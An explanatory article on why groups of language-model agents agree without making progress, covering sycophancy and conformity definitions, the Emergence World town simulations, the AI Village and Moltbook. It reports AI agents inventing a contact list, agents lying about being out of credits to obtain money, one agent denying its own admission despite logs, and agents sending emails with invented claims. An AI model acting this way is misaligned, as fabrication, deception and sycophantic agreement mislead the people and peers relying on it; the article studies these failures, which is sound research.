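# Agreement without progress in societies of language-model agents: causes and measurement

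## What does it mean for agents to agree without making progress?

Agreement without progress is a failure in which a group of language-model agents endorse one another's statements and plans, often at length and very politely, while their shared task hardly advances. The term describes only the outcome, because several different problems within the group can cause it, and all of them look like friendly, unproductive conversation in a transcript.

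### What an agent is, and what happens in a turn

A large language model on its own only takes in text and produces more text. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, with a memory and with tools that let it act on an environment, such as a file system or a simulated town. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness, which is ordinary code that builds the model's prompt, processes its answers, calls the tools and tracks the state of the task.

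Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, break the loop into steps: the agent plans, acts on the environment, observes the outcome and starts again. They do not count a system without this loop as an agent. They caution that saying an agent "plans" describes its outputs and does not imply human-like understanding or intent. The same caution applies to "agrees" and "promises".

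One pass around the loop is a turn. The harness assembles a context, which typically holds the agent's standing instructions, its memory, recent messages from other agents and the result of its last action. The model responds with text, which the harness either delivers to the other agents as a message or carries out as a tool call that changes the environment. Some systems make speech a tool. The agents in *Evaluating Generative Models as Interactive Emergent Representations of Human-Like Collaborative Behavior* (2026) talk through a function named "speak" and keep private notes through another. The instructions for "speak" tell the agent that it is important to acknowledge what others say and do, and to share its own thoughts as soon as possible. Where an agent gets one call per turn, every acknowledgement uses up a turn in which it could have done something else.

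Messages also accumulate. Li, Hammoud and colleagues (2023), in *CAMEL*, an early framework for agents that talk to each other, wrote this down for a pair in which agent U gives instructions (I) and agent A replies with solutions (S). If Mₜ is the set of all messages up to time t, then:

- Iₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ)
- Sₜ₊₁ = A(Mₜ, Iₜ₊₁)
- Mₜ₊₁ = Mₜ ∪ {(Iₜ₊₁, Sₜ₊₁)}

Each new instruction depends on the whole conversation so far, and each solution depends on that conversation plus the new instruction. Both are then added to the conversation. These equations have no term for the environment. Such a conversation can continue indefinitely even if nothing outside it changes, and a compliment in one message becomes part of the input for the next.

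### Societies, workflows and debates

Groups of models come in several forms, and evidence from one form does not automatically carry over to another.

In a fixed workflow, a programmer decides the order of the model calls in advance. One step might extract figures from an invoice and the next might check the total. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, do not count these pipelines as agents, although errors can still pass from one step to the next. These pipelines leave little room for empty agreement because no step has to persuade another.

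In a multi-agent debate, several models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds. Some debates let the debaters decide the outcome, while others use a model as judge. Researchers like debates because they are easy to score on questions with known answers. But a debate usually has no environment to change, so progress can only mean a better answer.

A simulated society puts several agents into a persistent environment where they can talk freely and choose their own actions. Emergence World, for example, ran five simulated towns for fifteen days. An agent in such a society can spend the whole day talking if nothing in its instructions or surroundings pushes it to act. The failure that concerns people most occurs in societies, but much of the careful measurement of why agents give way comes from debates and similar question-and-answer tests. Reid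 and colleagues warn in their 2025 report that conformity in a controlled test may look different in deployment, where social pressure can be subtler and an agent's position may be neither clearly right nor clearly wrong.

### Four terms

*Agreement* means that an agent endorses another agent's statement or plan, in a message or by a vote, for any reason.

*Sycophancy* is a narrower term for when an agent endorses a view because another party holds it, rather than because of evidence. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) defines it in a way that researchers can score. Let c be the user's claim, y the model's response and y* the correct answer. Agreement is sycophantic when y = c although y* ≠ c, and genuine when y = c = y*. The study counts only cases in which the model gives y* under a neutral prompt, so that a model that doesn't know the answer isn't counted as sycophantic. The test is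 clean, but it can't be used where there is no correct answer, such as when agents agree on a plan for the coming week.

*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) drops the requirement that the claim be false. It defines sycophancy as a model shifting towards a user's cue, such as a belief or a feeling, and losing its independent judgement as a result. That definition can cover plans, but it requires someone to judge whether the model lost its independent judgement, and people may disagree about that. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) applies the idea to agents in a debate, where sycophancy means excessive agreement in which an agent puts harmony ahead of its assigned role.

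*Conformity* means that an agent moves towards the answer most of its peers give, whatever the reason. It can be sensible. For example, an agent that has not measured a river should probably accept the figure given by three peers that have. To detect conformity, researchers compare the agent's private answer, which it gives alone, with its public answer, which it gives in front of its peers.

*Progress* is a change in the environment that brings a stated goal closer and can be checked by an observer without reading the agents' own claims. Similarly, Reid and colleagues recommend measuring how long a group takes to succeed by counting time in the environment and excluding time spent planning or negotiating.

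Agents can change their environment without making progress. The AI Village is a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a group chat and files. In 2025, one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a contact list of 93 people. Reid and colleagues (2026) report that another agent, Claude Sonnet, went to look up the list and created an empty file with a suitable name. The other agents then took the file as proof that the list was real, although creating it had brought the group no closer to having any contacts.

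### Four ways to build a bridge

An invented example shows how agents can agree without making progress. Four agents, Ana, Bo, Cy and Dee, live in a simulated town beside a river. Their instructions are to build a bridge, which takes forty planks. On each turn an agent can send a message, lay a plank or remove one, and a vote counts as a message. The simulation keeps its own count of the planks and stops when the bridge is complete or the group has used 200 turns. Ana proposes building at the narrowest point of the river, and the group votes.

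| Outcome | Votes for Ana's plan | Messages | Planks in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with progress | 4 of 4 | 20 | 40 |
| Agreement without progress | 4 of 4 | 200 | 0 |
| Progress without agreement | 2 of 4 | 90 | 40 |
| Neither | 1 of 4 | 110 | 0 |

Agents who agree on a plan make progress when they settle the site, divide the work and lay the planks. They can also vote just as unanimously without doing any of this. For example, Bo praises the plan, Cy suggests a coordination group to support it, everyone approves the group, and Dee thanks them all for their commitment. They continue this way until they run out of turns.

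The discussion looks worse when agents make progress without agreeing. Bo and Dee vote against the site and object to it until the end, but Ana and Cy lay all forty planks and finish the town's bridge. In the remaining case, the agents neither agree nor make progress. Ana and Bo start building at different sites, and each removes the other's planks to reuse them. They lay 45 planks and remove 45, so none are left in place.

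The approval rate, the share of all votes cast that are in favour, is 100 per cent both for the group that finished and for the group that never started, and 50 per cent for another group that finished. Ranking these runs by votes alone would therefore misjudge their progress, and ranking them by the warmth of their messages would be no better. The plank count shows how much each group built.

### Three failures that look alike

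The plank count does not show why a group stalled. The run with 200 messages and no planks, for example, could have stalled for at least three different reasons.

An agent may agree because it gave way to its peers. Suppose that Dee, asked alone, answers that the bank at the narrowest point is too soft to carry a bridge. In the meeting, the other three agents endorse that site without adding any information about the bank, and Dee then endorses it too. Dee's objection doesn't appear in the transcript, so a researcher needs the private answer to find it. Giving way also need not stop the work, since the four agents could still lay forty planks efficiently on soft ground.

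The evidence on agents giving way to their peers comes mostly from debates on questions with known answers. Even there, a wrong answer after discussion does not by itself show that the agents gave way. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) finds three separate pathways by which messages from peers make reasoning worse: sycophantic conformity, fragility to what is in the context, and failure of the mechanism that turns individual answers into a group answer. The importance of each pathway varies by model.

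Another possibility is that the conversation repeated itself. The agents restated the plan and thanked one another for restating it, without adding anything that could change another agent's view. A researcher can detect this by comparing successive messages and checking what each one adds. In *MARG* (2024), a system in which agents jointly review scientific papers, the lead agent thanked the workers for their feedback, the workers replied that it was welcome, the lead agent thanked them for replying, and so on. As a remedy, the developers added a special string that an agent could output instead of responding. These loops often began after the agents had completed the task, so they wasted computation but did not prevent progress. Li and colleagues had listed endless message loops among the first problems they encountered in 2023.

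Repetition by itself is weak evidence of failure. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) examined agents that use tools to carry out investigations. Agents using Gemini 3 Flash repeated steps in 71 per cent of successful runs and 59 per cent of failed ones. Some repetition is probably just part of exploring, but these were repeated investigative steps, and repeated pleasantries are harder to justify.

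The third possibility is that an agent promises to act and never does. Bo writes that he will bring ten planks, everyone thanks him, and on his next turn he sends another message instead of bringing them. This can happen without Bo yielding to anyone or repeating himself, so it can be detected only by comparing the messages with the log of tool calls. Li and colleagues also observed an early form of this, which they called "flake replies", where the assistant says it will do something and then doesn't. Project Sid, a simulation of agents living in the game Minecraft, is relevant to the same failure in a larger society.

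Some counts exist for the last two failures. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), by Cemri and colleagues, sorts the failures in more than 1,600 recorded runs of seven multi-agent frameworks into fourteen types, a scheme known as MAST. Meiklejohn (2026) reports in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* that the three most common types were repeated steps (15.7 per cent), actions that did not match the agent's reasoning (13.2 per cent) and failure to recognise that the task should end (12.4 per cent). These figures come from teams that developers built for particular tasks, not from open-ended societies. A mismatch between reasoning and action is also related to a broken promise but different from it, since an agent's peers may never see its reasoning.

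### When agreement is a fault

Agreement can still be useful. Two agents building a bridge from opposite banks need to agree on its line. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* explicitly distinguishes sycophancy from genuine agreement, warmth and changes of mind in response to new evidence. Voting can also improve answers, since several agents who vote may correct one another's individual errors, as Reid and colleagues note in their 2025 report.

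That benefit depends on the voters making different errors. Gradient Institute, which also produced both reports by Reid and colleagues, points out in its essay *Scaling sameness* that when the agents endorsing a claim are in effect one agent under several labels, their endorsements are weaker evidence than we tend to assume. The essay recommends testing such corroboration before trusting it.

Agreement becomes a fault when it replaces checking or doing the work. Dee might endorse the site without anyone examining the bank, or the group might approve a plan and then a committee to oversee it without starting the work. These faults need different remedies. A dissenting agent might get the bank examined, but it would not help a group that already has a sound plan and isn't carrying it out.

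### How the problem has been classified

The 2025 report by Reid and colleagues is a useful place to see how risk analysts divide this territory. It covers agents that a single organisation controls, and it lists six ways in which they can fail together:

- *cascading reliability failures*, in which one agent's error passes down the line;
- *inter-agent communication failures*, which include misreadings, lost information and conversational loops;
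- *monoculture collapse*, in which agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs;
- *conformity bias*, in which agents reinforce one another's errors;
- *deficient theory of mind*, in which agents misjudge what their peers know or will do;
- *mixed motive dynamics*, in which agents pursue individual goals to the detriment of the whole.

Giving way and going round in circles rightly have separate entries in the report. It rates exposure to conformity bias as high in loosely organised groups and lower where a central agent hands out the tasks. These ratings are judgements illustrated with hypothetical cases, not measured rates.

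The 2025 list has no separate entry for an agent that promises an action and doesn't take it. The 2026 report comes closer by listing, under communication failures, an agent that acts against its stated reasoning when other agents have relied on that reasoning. It also reclassifies conformity bias from a failure to a risk factor, a condition that makes failure more likely. The failure itself is now "false consensus", in which agents reinforce a shared wrong conclusion. This is an improvement, because a group can contain very agreeable agents and still complete its task.

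The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report* describes a different taxonomy, with three main failures: miscoordination, where agents fail to cooperate despite shared goals; conflict, where their goals differ; and collusion, where they cooperate in ways that others do not want. Miscoordination correctly describes our bridge builders' failure, but the category is broad.

MAST is finer-grained but does not classify failures of consensus well. *Autonomous Repair for Multi-Agent Systems via Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2026) reproduces eleven of its types, from repeated steps to ignored input, and none is conformity. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses MAST to classify conformity failures. In one case, pressure to align suppressed a correct minority view, which the study could classify as communication breakdown. In another, the agents' estimates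 settled around a midpoint, and no single type fitted cleanly. The study chose type 2.4 as the nearest match and described it as agents converging on different interpretations of the same target, but in the list that *Autonomous Repair* reproduces, type 2.4 is the withholding of information.

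## What happened when five simulated towns ran for fifteen days?

Emergence World is a simulation in which language-model agents live in a virtual town for weeks without a script. The New York company Emergence AI built it and ran five copies of the town side by side in spring 2026, changing only the model behind the agents. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Emergence World*.

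In one of the five towns, every agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. None of the ten agents voted, and all of them died within a week. In another, every agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents there approved nearly every proposal, and all of them survived. The evidence does not establish the popular claims that the first group died because they talked instead of acting, or that the second approved proposals without scrutiny.

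### The town and its rules

Each town had the same ten residents with the same jobs. For example, Genome was a scientist, Flora handled resources, and Anchor was a conflict mediator told to provoke disagreement whenever the others agreed too easily. Each town had more than 40 locations, New York's real weather and a feed of real news. Agents acted through more than 120 tools, including ones for walking, messaging, voting, blogging, punching, stealing and arson. Many tools worked only in certain places. For instance, an agent had to walk to the town hall to vote. Agents could call only one tool at a time, and speaking was also a tool call.

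Each agent's energy fell constantly, and an agent died if its energy reached zero. Recharging cost ComputeCredits, the town's currency, and each agent started with three. To earn more, an agent had to go to the Victory Arch, a landmark, and pitch its recent achievements with evidence such as a blog post or a log of code it had run. The other agents then voted on who deserved the grant of credits. An agent could also ask a neighbour for credits or steal them. But an honest agent couldn't survive for long on its own, because its income depended on its peers turning up and voting.

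Agents could also propose laws, new tools, new residents or the removal of existing ones. A proposal passed when 70 per cent of all agents supported it. A separate language model, the town hall administrator, then carried out the decision.

The agents had personal goals tied to their jobs, but the town as a whole had none, according to *Emergence World*, Emergence AI's own post about the study. This makes progress hard to judge. The closest thing to a shared goal that an observer could check was staying alive.

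Any empty agreement the towns produced went against the agents' instructions. The designers warned every agent in its prompt that it would lose energy and influence if it talked without acting. They also told agents to weigh each proposal critically and not to vote for everything. Under the town's starting constitution, only changes to the world counted as action.

### What the study measured

Akkil and colleagues score each town on eleven indicators and deliberately don't combine them into one number. Five of them bear on agreement and progress:

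- *Survival* is the number of agents alive after fifteen days. The same indicator also tracks new agents created by vote.
- *Approval rate* comes with three bands. The study treats 55 to 85 per cent as healthy, anything lower as gridlock and anything higher as rubber-stamping.
- *Public posts* are blog posts plus notices on the town billboard.
- *Constitutional articles* are new articles that the agents added to the constitution.
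- *New tools* are tools that the agents designed themselves and that the administrator registered for everyone to use.

| Town | Alive at end | Proposals | Votes | Approval rate | Public posts | New articles | New tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 58 | 332 | 98% | 249 | 32 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | 26 | 161 | 73% | 281 | 12 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10 | 10 | 35 | 80% | 18 | 0 | 0 |
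| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | 2 | 0 | none | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 of 10 | 59 | 178 | 63% | 360 | 15 | 1 |

The proposal and vote counts for the last four towns come from a company chart that Tyl (2026) transcribed in *Five Worlds, Five Fates*, a personal blog post.

Only survival and new tools measure a change in what the agents could do. A town could produce many posts and articles while nothing else happened. Unfortunately, none of the eleven indicators counts the messages agents sent one another, even though the best-known story about the study is about messages.

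### Did the GPT-5-mini agents talk themselves to death?

Under the heading "Talked Themselves to Death", Tyl writes that the agents spent the whole week in meetings, debating cooperation and drafting social contracts, and that none of them remembered to do what survival required. He gives no source for the meetings. If they happened as he describes, they would be a clear example of agreement without progress.

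The company's post reports only that the agents failed to take actions related to survival and all died within seven days. Akkil and colleagues write that the agents acted but did not coordinate. Angelo (2026) wrote in the Fortune magazine article *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest* that the agents forgot to prioritise their own survival. None of these accounts mentions the agents talking too much.

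The published indicators also don't suggest a week of meetings. The ten agents wrote twelve public posts and made two proposals, which nobody voted on. Agents could formally declare relationships with one another, such as collaborator or rival, but they seem to have declared only one of 90 possible links. Only 24 per cent of the buildings had visits from three or more agents, compared with 88 per cent in the Claude town.

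This evidence isn't conclusive, because agents could also talk through speech, whispers, broadcasts and direct messages, which each had their own tool and don't count as public posts. Counting the calls to those tools in each town would settle the question. Neither the paper nor the company's post includes such a count. Akkil and colleagues state that they are releasing the logs, but in mid-June 2026 the front page of the project's code repository, Emergence AI's *Emergence World*, still listed the full tool-call data as "coming soon".

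Akkil and colleagues report that 0.4 per cent of actions in this town broke the law, and the company counted two crimes. If both figures use the same definition of a crime, the ten agents took about 500 actions in their entire lives. A single agent in the Claude town, Kade, took 1,826. The estimate could easily be wrong because it rests on a rounded percentage and only two crimes. But if it's roughly right, these agents did very little of anything, including talking.

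The deaths may also have a more mundane explanation. Agents earned credits by pitching to one another and voting on the pitches. A group that never organised a vote on anything may well have failed to organise these votes too, leaving its members without credits to recharge. In that case the town needed more communication, or at least better-directed communication. This is a guess from the rules, and a count of pitches and recharges would test it.

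On the evidence so far, the GPT-5-mini town clearly made no progress, but it is a poor example of agreement because its agents did not endorse anything by voting.

The Gemini town better fits the picture of agents absorbed in talk. Akkil and colleagues describe its conversations as rich and philosophically dense, and label the outcome "shared hallucination" because the agents kept up elaborate stories with no basis in the recorded state of the world. The agents declared 43 of the 90 possible relationships, the most of any town. All ten survived, and they committed 683 crimes by the company's count.

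### What the Claude town achieved

The Claude agents ratified twelve measures on the first day, including a tax on inactive agents, a rule that public research claims must be testable, a reputation system and a market for exchanging credits. By the end, they had added 32 articles to the constitution's original five.

The effect of the laws is much less clear. Akkil and colleagues point out that the number of articles doesn't show whether anyone obeyed them. The study doesn't report, for example, how much the tax on inactivity collected or whether it made anyone more active. The one new tool was a "phase transition scanner", which the agents used six times, and the town created no new agents.

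The last two figures are weaker evidence than they seem that so much legislation achieved very little. No town registered more than one new tool, so the Claude town tied for the most. Creating a tool was also slow, since the agents had to pass a proposal, write the code and get it through a review. No town added any new residents, and a town where nobody had died had little reason to try.

The agents' survival is a strong reason not to call this town a failure. All ten were alive after fifteen days in an economy where staying alive took regular effort and other agents' votes, and they committed no crimes. Everyone in the Gemini town also survived, but there were hundreds of assaults, thefts and fires. If the task was to keep a society going, the Claude agents did it best.

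The agents in the Claude town weren't especially honest, though. Akkil and colleagues used a language model to flag possible lies in all five towns, then checked each flag against the records. The Claude town had the most confirmed cases of an agent claiming to be poor while it held unspent credits, with 18. In a typical message, the sender claimed that it had no credits and would shut down unless somebody sent one. The 18 cases overstate the number of separate lies, because one plea sent to five neighbours counts five times. Even so, a town can vote almost unanimously while its members deceive one another about money, and the researchers noticed the deception only because they compared the messages with the ledger.

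### What does 98 per cent approval mean?

The company's post describes the Claude town's voting as a rubber-stamp dynamic, with high participation and hardly any meaningful dissent. Akkil and colleagues also put the town in their rubber-stamp band, but they add that the large number of votes suggests active engagement, and elsewhere they class its governance as strong and deliberative. The 98 per cent figure is consistent with both descriptions, which suggests that it can't be used to choose between them.

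The study sets the band limits at 55 and 85 per cent without deriving them from anything or testing them against an independent measure of good deliberation. The bands also don't match the outcomes here. Of the three towns with approval rates in the healthy band, one died out, one had 683 crimes, and one lost seven of its ten agents. The only town in the rubber-stamp band was also the only one that kept its population and stayed peaceful. Five towns are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that a town in the healthy band can still fail.

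Small vote counts are another problem. The Grok town cast 35 votes, 28 of them in favour. Switching two votes from against to in favour would have changed the town's label from healthy to rubber-stamping.

The voting rule also distorts the approval rate. The proposer counts as an automatic supporter, so in a town of ten a proposal needs six more votes and passes as soon as it gets them. Suppose three of the other nine agents oppose a proposal and six support it. If the six supporters vote first, the proposal passes before any opponent has voted, and the recorded approval is 100 per cent. If the three opponents vote first, the recorded approval is six votes out of nine, or 67 per cent. The same set of opinions can therefore be classed as rubber-stamping or as healthy, depending on the order in which the agents vote.

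The Claude town's records fit this pattern. Its agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, an average of 5.7 per proposal, and the three proposals whose vote counts Akkil and colleagues print passed with exactly six. Some dissent may therefore have gone unrecorded because voting had already ended. But the rule can't fully explain the lack of dissent, because it applied equally in the Gemini town, where 27 per cent of votes were against. In the Claude town, only about seven votes in the whole run were against (Angelo mistakenly reports all 332 as in favour). Defeating a proposal takes four votes, so these could have stopped one proposal, or perhaps two. The Claude agents do seem to have been more reluctant to vote no, although the size of the difference is uncertain.

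Agents who were reluctant to vote no may still have deliberated, settling their disagreements before a nearly unanimous vote. They could comment on a proposal, and its author could then revise it. Flora's instructions also told her to lobby the others in person before a vote. Agents had a reason to propose things that others would accept, because passing a proposal gave them influence, one of the needs they had to maintain.

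The main evidence against this explanation is speed. Twelve measures in a day leave little room for hard bargaining, although language models do write quickly. Akkil and colleagues also looked for votes bought with credits or favours and confirmed two across all five towns, neither in the Claude town, which more or less rules out that kind of bargaining.

The agents may also have agreed partly because all ten were copies of one model and thought alike. But the Gemini and Grok towns also consisted of ten copies of one model, and their agents voted against proposals far more often. The content of the proposals may matter too. A rule that research claims should be testable is hard to oppose, while agents in a town with many arsonists have more to disagree about.

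To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would need to know how each proposal changed before the vote and what the agents privately thought of it. The study reports neither, although its logs and the agents' diaries may contain some of this information.

### The mixed town

The fifth town combined two Claude agents, two GPT-5-mini agents, three Grok agents and three Gemini agents. It had the lowest approval rate of the four towns that voted, at 63 per cent, and it produced the most public writing. Seven of its ten agents died.

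It also produced the study's clearest case of agreement without progress. After most of the population had died, the survivors passed a proposal to create a new resident, "Lux v1.07", and the town hall marked it as implemented. The survivors then spent several days preparing. They passed a welcome protocol and an act to restore the town's history, and two of them published a letter telling Lux that its arrival would change everything. Lux never appeared on the town's list of residents.

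The agents may not be entirely to blame for this failure, since the administrator was supposed to create new residents and the agents had no tool for doing so. But they could check the list of residents, and they continued the preparations anyway. The case also shows why an official status isn't good evidence of progress, since a researcher who counted proposals marked "implemented" would have counted this one as a success. It happened in the town with the most recorded dissent, so a lower approval rate doesn't rule out this kind of failure.

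The mixed town is better known for its crimes. In its post, the company reports that Claude agents, which were peaceful among themselves, began to intimidate and steal when they lived with other models. It suggests that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers. In interviews for Shaastra's *How AI agents' societies evolve* (2026), Akkil said that both hugs and crimes spread from one agent to the next. This would be conformity in behavior rather than in opinion.

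The two Claude agents committed only three offences in 8,168 actions. Kade committed all three, threatening Flora once and stealing from her twice after she had burned down Kade's home twice and the library twice. That looks more like retaliation than giving way to peers. The Grok agents changed far more, and in the other direction. Violations made up about 4.6 per cent of their actions in their own town but 0.4 per cent in the mixed one. So an agent's peers may well affect how it behaves, but the Claude agents are the weakest evidence for this.

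### How far to trust the numbers

These figures come from one run per town, which Akkil and colleagues chose as representative after running each version several times. They found that the general character of each town stayed the same while the exact numbers varied, but they don't give the number of runs or the size of the variation. So it's reasonable to believe that GPT-5-mini towns tend to die out without governing themselves, but much harder to know whether a second Claude town would also reach 98 per cent approval or, say, 88.

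The published accounts also disagree with one another in several places:

- *Grok's approval rate.* The company's post places it in the healthy range. The paper describes it as high and doesn't put it in a band. The chart's figure of 80 per cent supports the post.
- *The mixed town's approval rate.* The post sees the strongest evidence of real debate, and the paper sees a town close to gridlock. At 63 per cent it was eight points above the gridlock line.
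- *The mixed town's crimes.* The post counts 352 and the paper's breakdown by agent counts 237. The paper is also inconsistent about Flora, who set 28 fires in that breakdown and 56 in a later description of the same run.
- *Participation.* The paper credits the mixed town with the highest participation of all five. It had one more proposal than the Claude town but only about half as many votes.

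This means we can't conclude much from small differences between towns, but it doesn't change the basic contrast between a town that never voted and one that almost always voted yes.

The outcome labels also need some care, because the researchers assigned them by their own judgement. The category meant for towns like GPT-5-mini's, "dysfunction without governance", is defined as a case in which the population is intact. Every agent in that town was dead, so "collapse" would have been a better fit by the study's own definitions.

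The simulation used cheaper models to limit the cost of a long run, and the Grok agents ran on a variant without reasoning. Akkil and colleagues warn that larger models might behave differently, and they decline to rank the companies' models based on these results. Emergence AI has announced a second season with newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.4. If it publishes message counts this time, readers will be able to check whether the agents in a town that dies talked too much or hardly at all.

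## Does the same thing happen outside simulations?

Agents that use real tools or deal with real people sometimes agree at length and achieve little. Documented cases come from the AI Village, where agents pursue goals such as raising money for charity, and from two small businesses staffed by agents. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, the problem was different because most agents hardly responded to one another.

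Unlike the residents of Emergence World, these agents could email strangers, publish websites or sell goods. That makes some of their output easy to check, but the records of their conversations are incomplete.

| Setting | Talk | Output | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Village | One agent sent 355 messages in 30 hours | $2,000 for charity, a 23-person event, an online shop | The organisers |
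| Moltbook | 6.7 million comments in 40 days | No shared task | Outside researchers |
| HurumoAI | Over 150 messages in two hours, in one episode | A logo, a website and an AI service | Its founder, a journalist |
| Project Vend | No published count | A shop that rarely lost money by the end | Anthropic, which ran it |

### The AI Village and the list of 93 people

AI Digest, a research initiative, launched the AI Village in April 2025 with four agents that ran for two hours every weekday. Each agent has its own computer, internet access and a Google account, and the agents share a group chat. The team sets a new goal every one to four weeks. By December, 19 models had worked on 16 goals, according to Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, the team's own review.

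An agent in the Village takes one action per turn, either a computer action such as a click or a chat message, so talking uses up turns here too. AI Digest's *o1*, a profile of one early agent, counts 355 messages and 2,251 computer actions over 30 active hours, or about one message for every six actions. But computer actions don't always lead to progress either. Another agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro, spent most of two weeks failing to list a product for sale because it kept clicking in the wrong place.

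The invented contact list dates from spring 2025, when the agents were organising a live event in San Francisco. Three accounts together give this sequence:

1. OpenAI's o3 had the job of finding a venue. According to Hindustan Times' *Bot on earth?*, it drew up a budget instead and invented the list, which supposedly drew on its "alumni Slack", a chat group that didn't exist.
2. Claude Sonnet created the empty file that Reid and colleagues describe, and the other agents took it as proof.
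3. The belief spread to every agent and cost each of them more than eight hours, by Tekofsky's count.

At two hours a day, that was about four days of work. Village goals ran for between 20 and 80 hours, so the list would have taken roughly 10 to 40 per cent of a typical goal's time. The event still went ahead, and twenty-three people came to Dolores Park for an interactive story that the agents had written. However, people could still join the group chat at the time, and they helped the agents.

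Tekofsky attributes the spread of the belief to sycophantic agreement, which may be right, but the evidence for that cause is thin. The other agents had no reason at first to doubt a colleague who claimed to have a list, and nobody recorded what each of them would have answered in private. The clearer mistake came later, when they accepted an empty file as confirmation. Asking for one name and email address from the list would have exposed the problem.

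Christine Kozobarich, who followed the Village as an outside observer, describes a similar case in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. The agents spent a day searching for a document they had hallucinated. When humans told them that it didn't exist, they treated the correction as an attempt to deceive them. They took the long record of the search in their logs as evidence that there had been something to find. Kozobarich doesn't identify the document, so it may or may not be the contact list.

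### When sharing information helped

The same group chat improved the agents' results in a competition to play as many games as possible in a week. Agents announced which games they were beating, and others switched to those games and scored more than they would have alone. When the team repeated the exercise without letting the agents share information in the chat, the agents stuck with whichever game they had found first.

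This is the closest thing to a no-communication baseline in any of these cases, and the agents did better with communication. The agents that copied were conforming, and it helped them. One likely reason is that a game gives quick feedback, so an agent that followed a bad tip could find out within minutes. With the contact list, the agents had no comparable feedback. Tekofsky doesn't give the scores or the number of repeats, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

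Another of the team's comparisons is less favourable to groups. In a few experiments, a single agent pursuing one of the Village's goals was typically about as effective as the whole Village. The two results are compatible because a useful tip can raise every agent's individual score in a contest, while agents working on a joint goal may duplicate one another's work or follow the same wrong lead. But if one agent can do as well as a group of four or more, most of the group's effort is wasted even without a dramatic failure.

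### What changed with the models of 2026

The individual agents have improved a lot. Tekofsky writes that by the end of 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had not shown o3's habits of abandoning goals to work on spreadsheets and inventing resources. In a chess tournament, Claude Opus 4.5 played 15 matches, compared with 8 for Claude Sonnet 3.7. Adam Binksmith, director of Sage, the non-profit behind the experiment, told Hindustan Times that newer models had not repeated the kind of hallucination in which o3 referred to things like its "personal phone".

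By 2026 the Village had grown to 27 agents running for eight hours a day, and some of the group failures had persisted after the models changed. Kozobarich describes an example from a goal in which the agents built a role-playing game together. Each day they secretly rolled a virtual die, and any agent that rolled a one had to hide a reference to an egg in the code without being caught. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accidentally admitted in a public progress update that it had rolled a one, and Claude Opus 4.5 pointed this out. Sonnet denied it and insisted that the others were confusing its private memory with the chat, even after Claude Opus 4.6 produced the timestamped logs. Other agents began to doubt the evidence, some couldn't find the message, and Opus 4.5 apologised for spreading unverified information.

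This is better evidence of giving way than the contact list is, because Opus 4.5 started with the correct answer and abandoned it after a peer confidently denied it. But the game's rules gave every agent a reason to suspect the others, and Opus 4.5 had some grounds for doubt because other agents couldn't find the message. It might have held its position in an ordinary project.

A more recent fundraiser for Doctors Without Borders looks more like agreement without progress. The agents worried that people wouldn't trust a campaign run by AI, so they spent more effort on ways to verify the campaign than on reaching donors. This was partly because they had rules against contacting strangers. The team had introduced guidance of this kind after Claude agents tried in 2025 to send about 300 emails, most of which contained invented claims. The restriction was sensible, but it may have left the agents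 with little to do except prepare.

Kozobarich's most striking story is weaker evidence about the newer models. The agents were brainstorming uses for a tool that asks humans to do physical tasks, and Claude Opus 4 suggested an artwork visible from space. Gemini 2.5 reduced this to a scavenger hunt. The agents then called one another's additions "brilliant" and "highly creative" until the plan had become a "Global Data Mosaic", with buried time capsules, environmental sensors and a schedule covering 24 time zones. o3 began a flowchart for handling the data, but nobody built any of the project. All three of these models date from 2025, and the exchange took five minutes. The agents had also been encouraged to brainstorm, so some uncritical enthusiasm was to be expected.

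### Moltbook: many comments, few conversations

Moltbook, which opened in late January 2026, is a discussion site like Reddit, except that agents write the posts and comments and people mostly watch. Most of the agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that wakes an agent at regular intervals. The agent then fetches a checklist from Moltbook's server, with instructions to look at the feed and perhaps write something.

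The site sets no shared task, so researchers can't measure progress, but they can measure whether agents respond to one another. Because the posts are public, independent researchers could collect them. The site's figures are therefore the only ones in this section that don't come mainly from the people running the project.

Three studies counted replies over different periods. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) covers the first three and a half days, *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) covers nine days, and *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) covers forty.

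| Study | Comments | Depth of conversation | Reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | 115,031 | 93.5% of comments got no reply | 19.7% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 345,580 | 88.8% of comments answered a post directly | 4.1% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 6.7 million | In 85.6% of threads, no comment got a reply | 3.3% |

Reciprocity here is the share of reply links that go both ways, meaning that each agent has replied to the other at some point. The studies cite figures from 22 to 70 per cent for human networks, although the lowest is based on Twitter followers, not replies. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 91.4 per cent of post authors never commented in their own threads.

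The conversations were probably deeper than reported, because Moltbook's interface didn't let the crawler page through deep threads, so it missed some nested comments. To reduce the problem, the researchers collected 7,243 busy threads again in full. The two smaller datasets also show very shallow conversations, so the general finding looks secure.

#### Did the agents agree with one another?

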